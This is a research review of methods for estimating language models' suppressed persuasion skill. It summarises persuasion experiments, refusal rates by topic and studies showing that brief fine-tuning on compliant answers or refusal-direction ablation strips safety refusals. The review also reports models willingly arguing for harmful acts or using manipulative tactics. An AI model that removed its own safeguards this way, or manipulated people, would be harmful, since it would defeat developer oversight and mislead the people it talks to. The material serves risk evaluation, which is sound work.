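# Measuring suppressed persuasion skill in language models by fine-tuning and refusal ablation

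## Refusals, persuasion skill and upper-bound estimates

People often change their opinion on a political question after discussing it with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with leading models moved people's agreement with a policy by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 points for elite competitive debaters.

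Models also decline some persuasion tasks because their developers train them to. How often they decline varies greatly between models. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that, on extreme topics, GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro almost always did. A released model's score on a persuasion test therefore depends on both how well it argues and how often it agrees to argue, so a low score can result from weak arguments or frequent refusals.

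A model's latent skill is the persuasive ability it has but does not show because training makes it decline or hold back. To measure it, evaluators change the model so that it stops refusing, then run the test again. They may briefly train the model further on a few examples (light fine-tuning). Or they may find the one direction most associated with refusing in the numbers the model computes as it reads and writes, and delete it (refusal-direction ablation). "Refusal removal" refers to both methods.

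### How a model comes to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next word throughout an enormous body of text. The developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions. Most of the information in a model comes from this stage, including what human argument looks like. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

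Instruction training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations in which the reply does what the user asked. This stage and the ones after it also affect how persuasive the model is. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a range of open base models on the same 100,000 example conversations and compared them with models that companies had trained by undisclosed methods. In a direct comparison, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. An evaluator who removed refusals by discarding all training after pretraining would probably lose persuasive skill too.

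In safety training, developers teach a model which requests to refuse. They can train it on examples of harmful requests followed by polite refusals. They can also have raters compare pairs of replies and train the model to produce the kind they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. With either method, the model generalizes from the training examples, so it also refuses requests that merely resemble them. This generalization is imperfect, so a model may refuse a harmless request and accept a harmful one that is worded differently.

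A refusal here means a reply in which the model declines all or part of the task it was given. Refusals can also come from outside the model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that a company may run a separate classifier that scans for forbidden subjects and triggers an automatic non-answer. Changing the model's weights does not affect such a classifier.

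The stages are less separate in practice than in this outline. Bowen and colleagues note that a developer may train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, in which case there is no earlier copy that follows instructions but hasn't yet learned to refuse. Safety interventions can also begin during pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports experiments in which starting them earlier left models more willing to comply with harmless requests. So an evaluator often can't use a saved copy from before safety training, and someone has to make an equivalent model.

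### Measuring persuasion

In the usual experiment, people rate how far they agree with a statement, talk with the model, and then rate the statement again. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100 and were then randomly assigned a conversation partner. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants then rated the same position again. Between its two ratings, a control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political subject.

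The control group accounts for shifts in answers that are unrelated to persuasion, as when people reconsider or place the slider slightly differently the second time. If agreement rises by 14 points among people who talked with the persuader and by 2 among the controls, the persuasive effect, meaning the average change the model caused, is 12 points.

Studies measure persuasion against different baselines, which makes their figures hard to compare. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, reported the change from before to after the conversation. They used no control group that chatted about something else, because earlier experiments of the same design had found almost no change in such groups. They also admitted only people whose starting belief lay between 25 and 75, which left room to move in both directions.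 At Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave their control group information cards that favoured one side, so the effects they reported measure how much more persuasive conversation is than one-sided written material.

The measured effect also depends on when it is measured. Hackenburg and colleagues found an immediate effect of 12.9 points, which had shrunk to 1.9 when they contacted their participants again five to ten months later. The persuasive effects reported in this literature are nearly always immediate ones.

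Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and some topics are too dangerous to test on them, so many evaluations use a second language model as the listener. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine automated tests on the same fifteen models and found that the rankings agreed only weakly. Part of the disagreement came from refusals, which only some tests provoke.

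### Willingness and ability

The attempt rate is the share of conversations, or of turns within them, in which the model argues for its assigned position. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that measures only this rate. It defines an attempt as any text that appears intended to shape someone's beliefs or intentions, whether or not it succeeds. A second model classifies each reply as containing an attempt or not, and its labels matched the majority of human labellers 84% of the time.

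Their test distinguishes refusals from replies that continue the conversation without trying to persuade. One model, told to promote a crime, instead wrote about how the police investigate it. A count of refusals alone would miss that reply. Attempts also became rarer as conversations went on, so the measured rate depends on whether turns or whole conversations are counted. Costello and colleagues classified each conversation by the model's first substantive turn.

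Attempt rate is also different from how manipulative the attempts are. Akbulut and colleagues gave one model a hidden persuasive goal under two sets of instructions. When told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, the model used at least one in 30.3% of its replies in the public-policy conversations, compared with 8.8% without that instruction. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs on policy, so counting a model's manipulative tactics is a poor substitute for measuring its effect on beliefs.

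Attempt rate and ability combine in a simple way. Let *a* be the attempt rate, *e1* the average effect in conversations where the model tries, and *e0* the average effect in conversations where it does not. Then:

measured effect = *a* × *e1* + (1 − *a*) × *e0*

This is a weighted average, so it is exact as long as every conversation falls into one of the two groups. For example, a hypothetical model tries to persuade people in 70% of conversations and moves them 12 points when it does. If its refusals have no effect, the measured effect is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 0 = 8.4 points. But a model that declines to argue for a claim may explain why the claim is wrong, and so push people the other way. If *e0*, the effect of a refusal, is −5 points, the measured effect falls to 6.9, even though the model's skill when it tries is still 12.

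Negative values of *e0* do occur. In one experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for a conspiracy theory using only truthful arguments. It complied in 85.2% of conversations. In the rest, where it often ended up arguing against the theory, belief fell by 14.4 points. Belief rose by 4.55 points across all conversations, so solving the equation for *e1* gives about 7.8. The failures to comply, about one conversation in seven, thus lowered the measured effect by more than 3 points.

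The same calculation is unreliable when a model rarely tries. Given the same kind of task with permission to invent evidence, GPT-5.2 attempted it in only 21.4% of conversations, and belief in the conspiracy fell by 14.0 points on average. If the other conversations lowered belief by 18 points, the attempts raised it by less than 1 point, but if the others lowered it by 22, the attempts raised it by more than 15. At this attempt rate, an error in *e0* produces an error almost four times as large in *e1*. Measuring *e1* directly from the attempts is better, but with roughly 160 participants for each combination of model and instruction, there were perhaps only 34 such conversations.

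Many evaluators leave refusals out of the average or do something similar, but there is no consistent practice. Of the seven academic studies whose tests Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted, five do not mention refusals. Scoring refusals as zero measures how persuasive the model is in ordinary use, while leaving them out measures how persuasive it is when it complies. The two scores can differ widely. In one of the nine tests, which asked for a paragraph supporting a false claim, GPT-5.6-Sol corrected the claim instead in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did support the claim, it convinced the listening model 91% of the time, against a median of 63% across models.

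That 91% should still be interpreted with care, because the conversations in which a model tries are not a random sample of all conversations. A model may argue for mild or plausible claims and refuse outlandish ones, in which case its success on the first kind may not predict its success on the second. A model may also refuse every time, which leaves *e1* undefined. Claude-Fable-5.1 did this in a game where the task was to trick a partner into saying a secret word. Removing refusals can address both problems, because it aims to bring *a* close to 1 on every topic, including those the released model would refuse.

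### Why risk assessors want an upper bound

The released model's score is the right measure of what ordinary users will encounter. Risk assessors also need to know what the model can do without its refusals, because the people most likely to manipulate on purpose have a reason to remove them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most capable models commit to assess. Bowen and colleagues list several ways people might get around refusals: prompts that bypass the model's restrictions, commercial fine-tuning services, and theft of the weights, which is unnecessary if the developer has published them.

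For such a user, 12 points is a more accurate estimate than 8.4 in the invented example. The gap between the two figures widens as safety training improves. For example, a model with the same skill that tried to persuade in only one conversation in ten, and had no effect in the others, would score 1.2.

The assessor wants an upper-bound estimate, a figure that the model's true persuasive effect should not exceed under the most effective realistic use. If that figure is tolerable, the developer does not need to rely on its safeguards holding. The natural way to get the estimate is to measure a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained to follow requests without refusing, usually for internal testing. Companies mostly keep these versions to themselves, so outside evaluators who want a comparable measurement have to remove the refusals themselves.

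Refusal is only one of the things that can lower a score. Results also depend on elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, sampling or training. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average effect was 8.34 points when models were simply told to be as persuasive as possible and 10.60 when they were told to focus on facts and evidence. This gain did not require removing refusals. Because evaluators can never be sure they have found the best prompt or tools, Bowen and colleagues advise treating capability results as lower bounds and adding a safety margin, even when the model does not refuse. This advice is hard to reconcile with using the same test to get an upper bound.

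The rest of the discussion therefore addresses two questions. The first is whether removing refusals restores the skill the model already had. Removal changes the model, which may then argue better or worse than the original would have if it had been willing. The attempt rate helps distinguish some of these cases. For example, if the invented model's true score is 12 but it scores 10 after removal, it may still be refusing about one conversation in six, or it may be trying every time with less skill. The second question is whether the restored score is a maximum. A model could recover all its original skill and still perform worse in the test than it could for a determined user with better prompts.

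## Which persuasion requests models refuse

How often a model refuses to persuade varies widely by topic, and so does the amount of skill that its refusals can hide.

### The Attempt to Persuade Eval

Kowal and colleagues introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) in 2025 to test whether models attempt to persuade. It covers 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories. Harmless facts and harmless opinions serve as baselines. The other categories are controversial social and political issues, conspiracy theories, statements that would weaken human control over AI, and plainly harmful acts such as murder, torture and human trafficking.

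Each conversation is between two language models. One is instructed to persuade the user of a statement. The other plays the user, who disagrees with the statement, starts with a belief between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale, and opens by explaining why. They usually talk for three rounds. A third model reads the conversation and labels whether the persuader's latest message attempts to persuade, and a separate classifier checks for refusals.

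The judge agreed with human labellers 84% of the time on average, but only 77% of the time on plainly harmful topics. The researchers left outright refusals out of this comparison because they were too easy to label, so agreement across all replies is probably higher. When they repeated the test on GPT-4o with five judges and two simulated listeners, its attempt rate on plainly harmful topics ranged from 56% to 74%. An uncertainty of that size makes small differences between models hard to interpret, though it hardly matters when one model scores 5% and another 90%.

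APE uses yes-or-no labels because the judge could not reliably grade how strongly a model was trying to persuade. When the researchers told a model to persuade at a given strength on a 100-point scale, the judge identified that strength only about 2% of the time, barely better than guessing. APE therefore counts a half-hearted argument the same as a determined one.

### Refusals by topic, 2025 to 2026

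In the 2025 results, every model argued for the harmless facts and opinions every time. Most also argued for the controversial statements and conspiracy theories, though some models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, declined some of both. The models differed much more on plainly harmful topics. Several almost always refused, but GPT-4o argued for 59 of the 100 statements. In further runs on particular kinds of harm, its attempt rate ranged from 48% for mass murder to 91% for torture.

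Kowal and colleagues then asked GPT-4o for direct help with the same 100 harmful acts, and it refused every time. Its safety training evidently covered requests for help with a crime much better than requests to talk someone else into one. A low rate of harmful answers to direct requests is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse requests for harmful persuasion.

Kowal and colleagues tested newer models in February 2026. The table combines their figures for plainly harmful topics with the earlier ones.

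| Model | Attempt rate on plainly harmful topics |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% |
| Claude 4 Opus | about 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | below 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | below 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning | about 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | about 25% |

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 also refused 15 to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on undermining human control. If refusals have no effect on belief, tests that count them understate the models' persuasion skill by up to a fifth on these topics and by more than nine-tenths on plainly harmful ones.

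Gemini 3 Pro's results depended heavily on its reasoning setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. Refusals would appear to hide a tenth of its skill on harmful topics at the low setting and three-quarters at the high setting. Results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every setting. The wording of the instructions mattered less. Gemini 3 Pro still argued for 75% of the harmful statements after the researchers removed two sentences, one describing the task as research and one urging the model to try its hardest. Attempt rates also rose and fell across its predecessors, so a rate measured on one version may not hold for the next.

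For models of late 2026, the best evidence comes from nine automated tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran on fifteen models. Models rarely refused rational persuasion, which means arguing openly from reasons and evidence. Refusals were concentrated in tests of manipulation, where the model deceives or exploits the listener. Refusal rates exceeded 25% in only seven of the 135 combinations of model and test, and six of those involved Claude-Fable-5.1 or GPT-OSS-120B. Both models refused almost every round of MakeMePay, a game in which the model plays a con artist seeking a donation from a simulated person. Claude-Fable-5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five rational persuasion tests and in the bottom two on all three manipulation tests that gave reliable scores. Given its refusals, its low manipulation scores are weak evidence of how well it can manipulate.

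In the test that asked for a paragraph supporting a false claim, models refused or corrected the claim in 12% to 84% of their paragraphs, depending on the model. More generally capable models tended to do so more often (rank correlation 0.76). If that pattern holds on other topics, tests of released models will understate persuasion skill most for the most capable models. None of the nine tests covers violence or terrorism, so they do not update APE's figures for the most dangerous topics.

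A provider's classifiers can raise a model's refusal rate at two points. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a classifier that stops a request before or during the reply from one that filters the finished text.

### Google's tests of attempts and effects

Google's manipulation tests measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) and how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour (efficacy).

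Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study in which 610 people in Britain either talked with a chatbot or read flashcards arguing for or against a position. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for an assigned position and gave it manipulative tactics it could use. Gemini 3 Pro used these tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Both models influenced people more than the flashcards did on most measures, but the difference in influence between the two models was not statistically significant. Google relies mainly on efficacy to decide whether a model has reached the company's danger threshold, and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not.

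Kowal and colleagues criticised this evidence because some error bars covered almost the whole chart. On one measure, the odds that a person switched sides were more than twice as high with Gemini 3 Pro as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet the study was too small to establish a difference. They argue that Gemini 3 Pro is most likely both more willing to persuade and better at it. The data are too imprecise to confirm this or to rule out a large increase. An assessor who wants an upper bound should use the top of the error bar, so a finding of no significant difference offers little reassurance.

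Google's report also describes outside testers who ran about 75,000 prompts on subjects including extremism and found few overtly harmful responses. This seems to conflict with APE, where Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly everything. But the testers used a slightly earlier version of the model, and their prompts may have asked for different things. The kind of request can matter a lot, since GPT-4o refused to help with acts that it was willing to promote.

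Google has since published less detail about at least one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, thezvi observed that the company gave only a quick summary of the model's safety tests.

The larger study by Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, investments and health supplements with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and results in one domain did not predict those in another. People in India responded differently from people in the other two countries on nearly every measure compared. So even without refusals, a persuasive effect measured on one topic in one country is a poor estimate of the effect on other topics or in other countries.

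### Scores before and after safety training

A developer can measure hidden skill more directly by testing a model before and after refusal training. OpenAI did this for several models in 2024 and early 2025, calling the versions without this training "pre-mitigation". It published the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model.

The clearest case of refusal is in OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024). People saw pairs of short political messages by different models and chose the more persuasive one. The pre-mitigation version of o1 won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, so the two were about equally persuasive. The released o1 has no score because it refused the task. Its refusals hid all of its skill at writing political messages, which researchers routinely test on people.

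In MakeMePay, by contrast, safety training had no clear effect on o1. The pre-mitigation version obtained a payment in 24% of games and the released version in 27%, a gap that chance could easily produce with 1,000 games per version. The released version collected slightly less money, 4% of the total available compared with 5%. Safety training did significantly reduce the payments to two related models, o1-mini and o1-preview. It also reduced the payments to o3-mini, which had obtained one in 79% of games before mitigation, according to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*. The gap between a model's two versions on one test is therefore a poor guide to the gap for another model, even one from the same company.

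OpenAI later left out some of these comparisons. Its *Deep research System Card* explains that it shows no pre-mitigation scores for persuasion because the model "does not refuse on this task", so the released version represents the most that testers could elicit. OpenAI also warns that the results are probably lower bounds, since better tools or prompts could raise them. These statements are consistent only if the first means that removing refusals would not raise the scores.

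Even that narrower claim is doubtful, because a model can comply and still hold back or choose a weak strategy. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that GPT-4.5 often asked for just two or three dollars in MakeMePay. The model obtained a payment in 57% of games, more than any other model compared, but collected less money overall than deep research did.

Developers also can't assume that models will keep accepting a task. OpenAI used MakeMeSay, the secret-word game, partly because asking a model to play a game did not violate its policies, but two years later Claude-Fable-5.1 refused every round.

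Anthropic ran a more realistic test with a refusal-free ("helpful-only") version of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, which summarises part of the model's April 2026 system card, this version ran influence campaigns on a simulated social media platform with moderators and opponents. One scenario involved discouraging people from voting.

### Holding back without refusing

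A model can also fail to persuade without declining the task, as when it changes the subject. Kowal and colleagues found that Qwen3-32b often did this on harmful topics, but they could not tell whether it lacked the skill to make the argument or had the skill and avoided using it.

When the researchers extended APE to ten rounds, models also drifted onto side topics or switched sides and began agreeing with the listener, who starts out opposed to the statement.

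Models also drift for reasons other than safety training. On harmless facts, which a model has no reason to refuse, the judge counted 0 messages without a persuasion attempt in the first round, 8 in the second and 37 in the third. These are few compared with the 2,970 attempts in the same category, but they show that models can drift even when the task is harmless. Removing refusals would not necessarily fix this. Because the drift increased each round, APE's usual three rounds may overstate how consistently a model would argue in a longer conversation.

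Hedging is harder to detect because APE would still count an attempt if a model argued for its position but added so many qualifications that the argument lost force. The health experiments by Akbulut and colleagues may contain an example. When the model had a persuasive goal but no instruction to manipulate, it was less likely than the information cards to strengthen people's existing preference for a supplement. Participants also found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable than in the other domains. The researchers suggest that safety training on health topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. But the health cards, written as reviews from focus groups, were unusually persuasive, which would make the model look weaker by comparison. Testing the same model without its safety training could separate these explanations.

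### Topics that researchers cannot test on people

Models refuse most often on topics where testing their persuasion on people would be unethical. Kowal and colleagues rule out such experiments for subjects like terrorism, because even a low success rate could cause serious harm. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they invented the supplements, investment funds and charities in their study and told participants the truth afterwards. King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the study leaves out terrorism and child safety, for which Google tests its safeguards separately. Google is still working out how to study persuasion ethically in higher-stakes situations, such as discussions of deeply held beliefs.

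Persuasion skill is easiest to measure with human participants on topics where refusals hide little of it. On harmful topics, evaluators can remove the refusals and count how often the model then tries to persuade, but they can't ethically test how many people it would convince.

The available substitutes are weak. Extrapolating from safer topics is risky because results for investments do not even predict results for health supplements. Simulated listeners avoid the ethical problem but may not respond as people do, and they can also change the persuader's behaviour. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones. Automated tests also disagree most about the strongest models, which matter most. Among the five strongest models tested by Dementaviciute and colleagues, the average correlation between the rankings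 from different tests was zero.

Some models refuse to argue for conspiracy theories or political messages, but researchers can still test such arguments on people with suitable precautions. An evaluator can measure the effect on people before and after removing the refusals, and check whether it rises as much as expected from the attempt rate. The result would still be weak evidence of how well the same model could recruit for a terrorist group.

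## Light fine-tuning of open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, as Meta does with Llama and Alibaba with Qwen, anyone can download the model and train it further. To remove refusals, evaluators pair requests the model would normally refuse with answers that comply, then briefly train the model on these pairs. This usually removes most refusals, but it often makes the model's answers worse too.

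### What the training changes

Fine-tuning has the same objective as pretraining, which is to predict the next word. (Models actually process tokens, which are words or parts of words.) For a request *x* and a training answer consisting of the words *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training minimises this loss:

loss = −Σ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gives each word of the answer, based on the request and the words before it. Unlikely words add the most to the loss. For example, if a safety-trained model gives the first word of a compliant answer a probability of 0.001 and a later word 0.5, the first word adds 6.9 to the loss and the later one adds 0.7. Training therefore has much more to correct at the start of the answer.

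Evaluators often use a cheap method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. Instead of changing a matrix W directly, LoRA leaves it fixed and trains a correction made of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has *d* rows and *k* columns, then B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r* is small. The product BA has the same shape as W but can change the matrix's output in at most *r* independent directions, which is why it is called "low-rank". If *d* and *k* are both 4,000 and *r* is 10, W contains 16 million numbers, while B and A together contain 80,000.

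This restriction helps protect the model's other abilities. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 ordinary, harmless examples. When training could change every weight, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 69% to 55%. With a low-rank update, it fell only to 68%. The low-rank update also left refusals intact, whereas full training raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 6% to 75%. Low-rank updates can still remove refusals if the training answers comply with requests the model would refuse.

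### Why a few examples are enough

One influential explanation, from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, is that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a reply. The researchers tested two base models without safety training, which gave harmful answers to 69% and 85% of harmful requests. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", those rates fell to 2% and 1%. The models had already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training mostly needed to teach them to begin one.

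Such a small change is easy to reverse. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2 model on compliant answers, the opening words had the highest loss and changed the most. After six weight updates, the model answered 87.9% of harmful requests, up from 1.5%.

Later work has tried to explain why safety training is so shallow. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, proved that training has little effect on words the base model already predicts confidently. If the model gives each later word of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions for those words (how strongly they respond to changes in the weights) is below C√(2ε), for a constant C. But the probabilities they measured after the opening were only around 0.5, where the bound is too loose to limit the gradient. The theorem therefore supports the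 general idea but doesn't explain the size of the effect. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another explanation, that early words receive more of the learning signal because they influence every later prediction.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, looked for the same pattern inside the models. They compared 18 base models with their instruction-trained versions. The base models' internal activations already differed between harmful and harmless requests, and later training did not consistently make that difference clearer. In all 18 pairs, however, later training strengthened the computation that makes refusal words more likely. In six models that reason before answering, this computation stayed weak during the reasoning and became strong only as the answer began.

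Refusals are also easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples had weakened a model's refusals, Guo and colleagues brought harmful answers back to 0% with ten safety examples. Ten examples are unlikely to teach a model from scratch which requests are harmful, so the weakened model had probably kept that information.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged safety-training method that suppressed unsafe words about three times as strongly overall as standard training, including well past the opening of a reply. Fine-tuning that removes refusals from one model may therefore be too light for another, so evaluators need to measure the attempt rate again after fine-tuning.

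### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might stop refusing because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because that distinction no longer leads to a refusal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. All the training examples were harmless, so the study concerns refusals lost by accident. In 84 of the versions, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

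The researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a request is harmful. They trained the probes on the original models, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. An unchanged probe works only if the fine-tuned model still represents harmfulness in much the same way, whereas a retrained probe might have found it in a new form.

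At the last word of the request, the frozen probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The AUROC was at least 0.9987. This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher harm score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The versions differed just before the answer began, where those with weakened refusals retained a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% for the others. The more a version's compliance with harmful requests had risen, the less separation remained (rank correlation −0.87). Within a single model, the harmful requests it complied with had moved furthest towards the harmless ones.

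These results suggest that the model still recognizes harm but that this recognition is less likely to lead to refusal. They do not prove it, because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. The near-perfect scores also depend partly on the choice of requests. On requests from other sources, the probes were less accurate even on the original models, and versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request.

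Removing refusals on purpose may disturb a model's recognition of harm more than weakening them by accident. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on compliant answers to harmful requests. Frozen probes still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995, though the two were also well separated in base models without safety training. In the coding models studied in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), harmful fine-tuning cut the probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. It also changed the representation of harm considerably, rotating the internal directions associated with harmfulness by an average of 54 degrees.

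A fine-tuned model may therefore argue for a harmful position in a persuasion test while still representing it as harmful. It might then hedge or choose weaker arguments, though none of these studies tested whether it does.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimated how much dangerous ability refusals hide in models of different sizes. They tested Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion, using this measure:

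effective capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on a hazardous subject that the model answers correctly. Compliance is the share of open-ended dangerous requests that it answers instead of refusing. The safety gap is the difference between the model's effective capability before and after refusal removal.

The table shows the models' accuracy multiplied by their compliance for biology, before and after fine-tuning on a few dozen compliant answers. It also shows the quality of their answers to harmless questions, including after refusal-direction ablation.

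| Model | Effective capability: original | Effective capability: fine-tuned | Quality: original | Quality: fine-tuned | Quality: ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 80% | 58% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 93% | 70% | 92% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 97% | 84% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | 97% | 92% | not available |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 69% | 55% | not available |
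| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.74 | 93% | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 0.18 | 0.77 | 97% | 89% | 97% |

The gap generally grows with model size, from 0.32 to 0.65 in the Llama models, partly because larger models know more. Fine-tuning also removed refusals more completely from the largest Llama model than from the smallest. Afterwards, the largest complied with 80% of requests and the smallest with 58%. The smaller Qwen models refused less to begin with, so fine-tuning had less to uncover.

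The smallest Qwen model became less compliant after fine-tuning, and its accuracy fell. Its supposedly refusal-free version therefore scored lower than the original, so using that score as an upper bound would have been a mistake.

Dombrowski and colleagues caution that both families have fairly limited safeguards. They did not test models designed to resist fine-tuning, so the size of the gap in those models is unknown.

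Fine-tuning barely changed multiple-choice accuracy in most models. To check for other damage, the researchers had another language model grade answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. Answer quality typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points after fine-tuning, with smaller losses in larger models, but hardly changed after ablation. In the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, fine-tuning lowered quality by only five points, but the researchers did not manage to make a good ablated version for comparison.

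### Why the formula fails for persuasion

Multiplying accuracy by compliance works reasonably well for multiple-choice knowledge because evaluators can measure the two separately. The questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them. Even if a model would refuse, evaluators can compare the probabilities it gives to the letters A, B, C and D and take the most likely letter as its answer. This lets them measure the original model's knowledge without first making it compliant.

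The product is still only a proxy. It overestimates the danger if a model knows the facts behind a dangerous request but can't turn them into useful instructions. A direct test would compare the model's answers to realistic dangerous requests with expert answers. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such test, and publishing one could be dangerous.

Persuasion tasks have no correct answers to score against, since the same argument may convince one listener and irritate another. Evaluators therefore can't measure persuasion skill from the probability a model assigns to a multiple-choice letter. They have to let the model write an argument and then measure whether it changes anyone's mind. This works only if the model complies, and if evaluators fine-tune the model to make it comply, they measure the skill of the altered model rather than the original.

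Quality of expression is also part of persuasion skill. After fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's biology accuracy was still 73%, but the quality of its trivia answers had fallen from 93% to 70%. A multiple-choice test misses this loss, but a persuasion test might detect it, since unclear or poorly developed arguments probably convince fewer people. However, trivia answers are much shorter than political conversations, so the 23-point drop is not an estimate of lost persuasive effect.

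A loss of skill can outweigh the gain from removing refusals. The hypothetical model above, which attempts persuasion in 70% of conversations and moves people 12 points when it does, scored 8.4. If fine-tuning raises the attempt rate to 100% but reduces skill by more than 30%, the new score is below 8.4. For a model that already attempts persuasion 95% of the time, a skill loss of just over 5% is enough to lower the score. Fine-tuning is therefore most informative for models and topics with many refusals. Where refusals are rare, the released model may give the higher and more useful score.

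### Removing refusals or teaching new skills

Fine-tuning can also raise a score by teaching the model something new. OpenAI separated the two effects in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study of its open-weight model gpt-oss. OpenAI first trained a version with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. This version's refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its performance on general benchmarks, so fine-tuning does not always cause the loss of quality seen in the Safety Gap Toolkit's results.

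The researchers then trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, combining the anti-refusal training with specialist material and practice using a web browser. Its scores rose substantially on many biology tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains partly to fewer refusals and partly to greater ability. On one test, the released model scored zero because it refused, so comparing only the released and final versions would not have separated the two effects.

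Evaluators who want to measure latent persuasion skill should distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an existing ability from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. If the training answers are themselves skilled arguments, a higher score could mean that the model has become more willing to persuade, that it has learned to argue better, or both. Training a model specifically to be persuasive instead tests how persuasive it could become. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions of the distinction between eliciting and teaching an ability.

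Light fine-tuning on a few dozen answers provides too little information to teach a model a broad skill such as persuasion, so most of the skill it shows afterwards was probably there before. The training may still change the model's style, for example by making its answers shorter or blunter, and style can affect how persuasive it is. A small training set may also fail to bring out everything the model can do, as *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025) acknowledges.

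## Fine-tuning through a provider's interface, and its test on people

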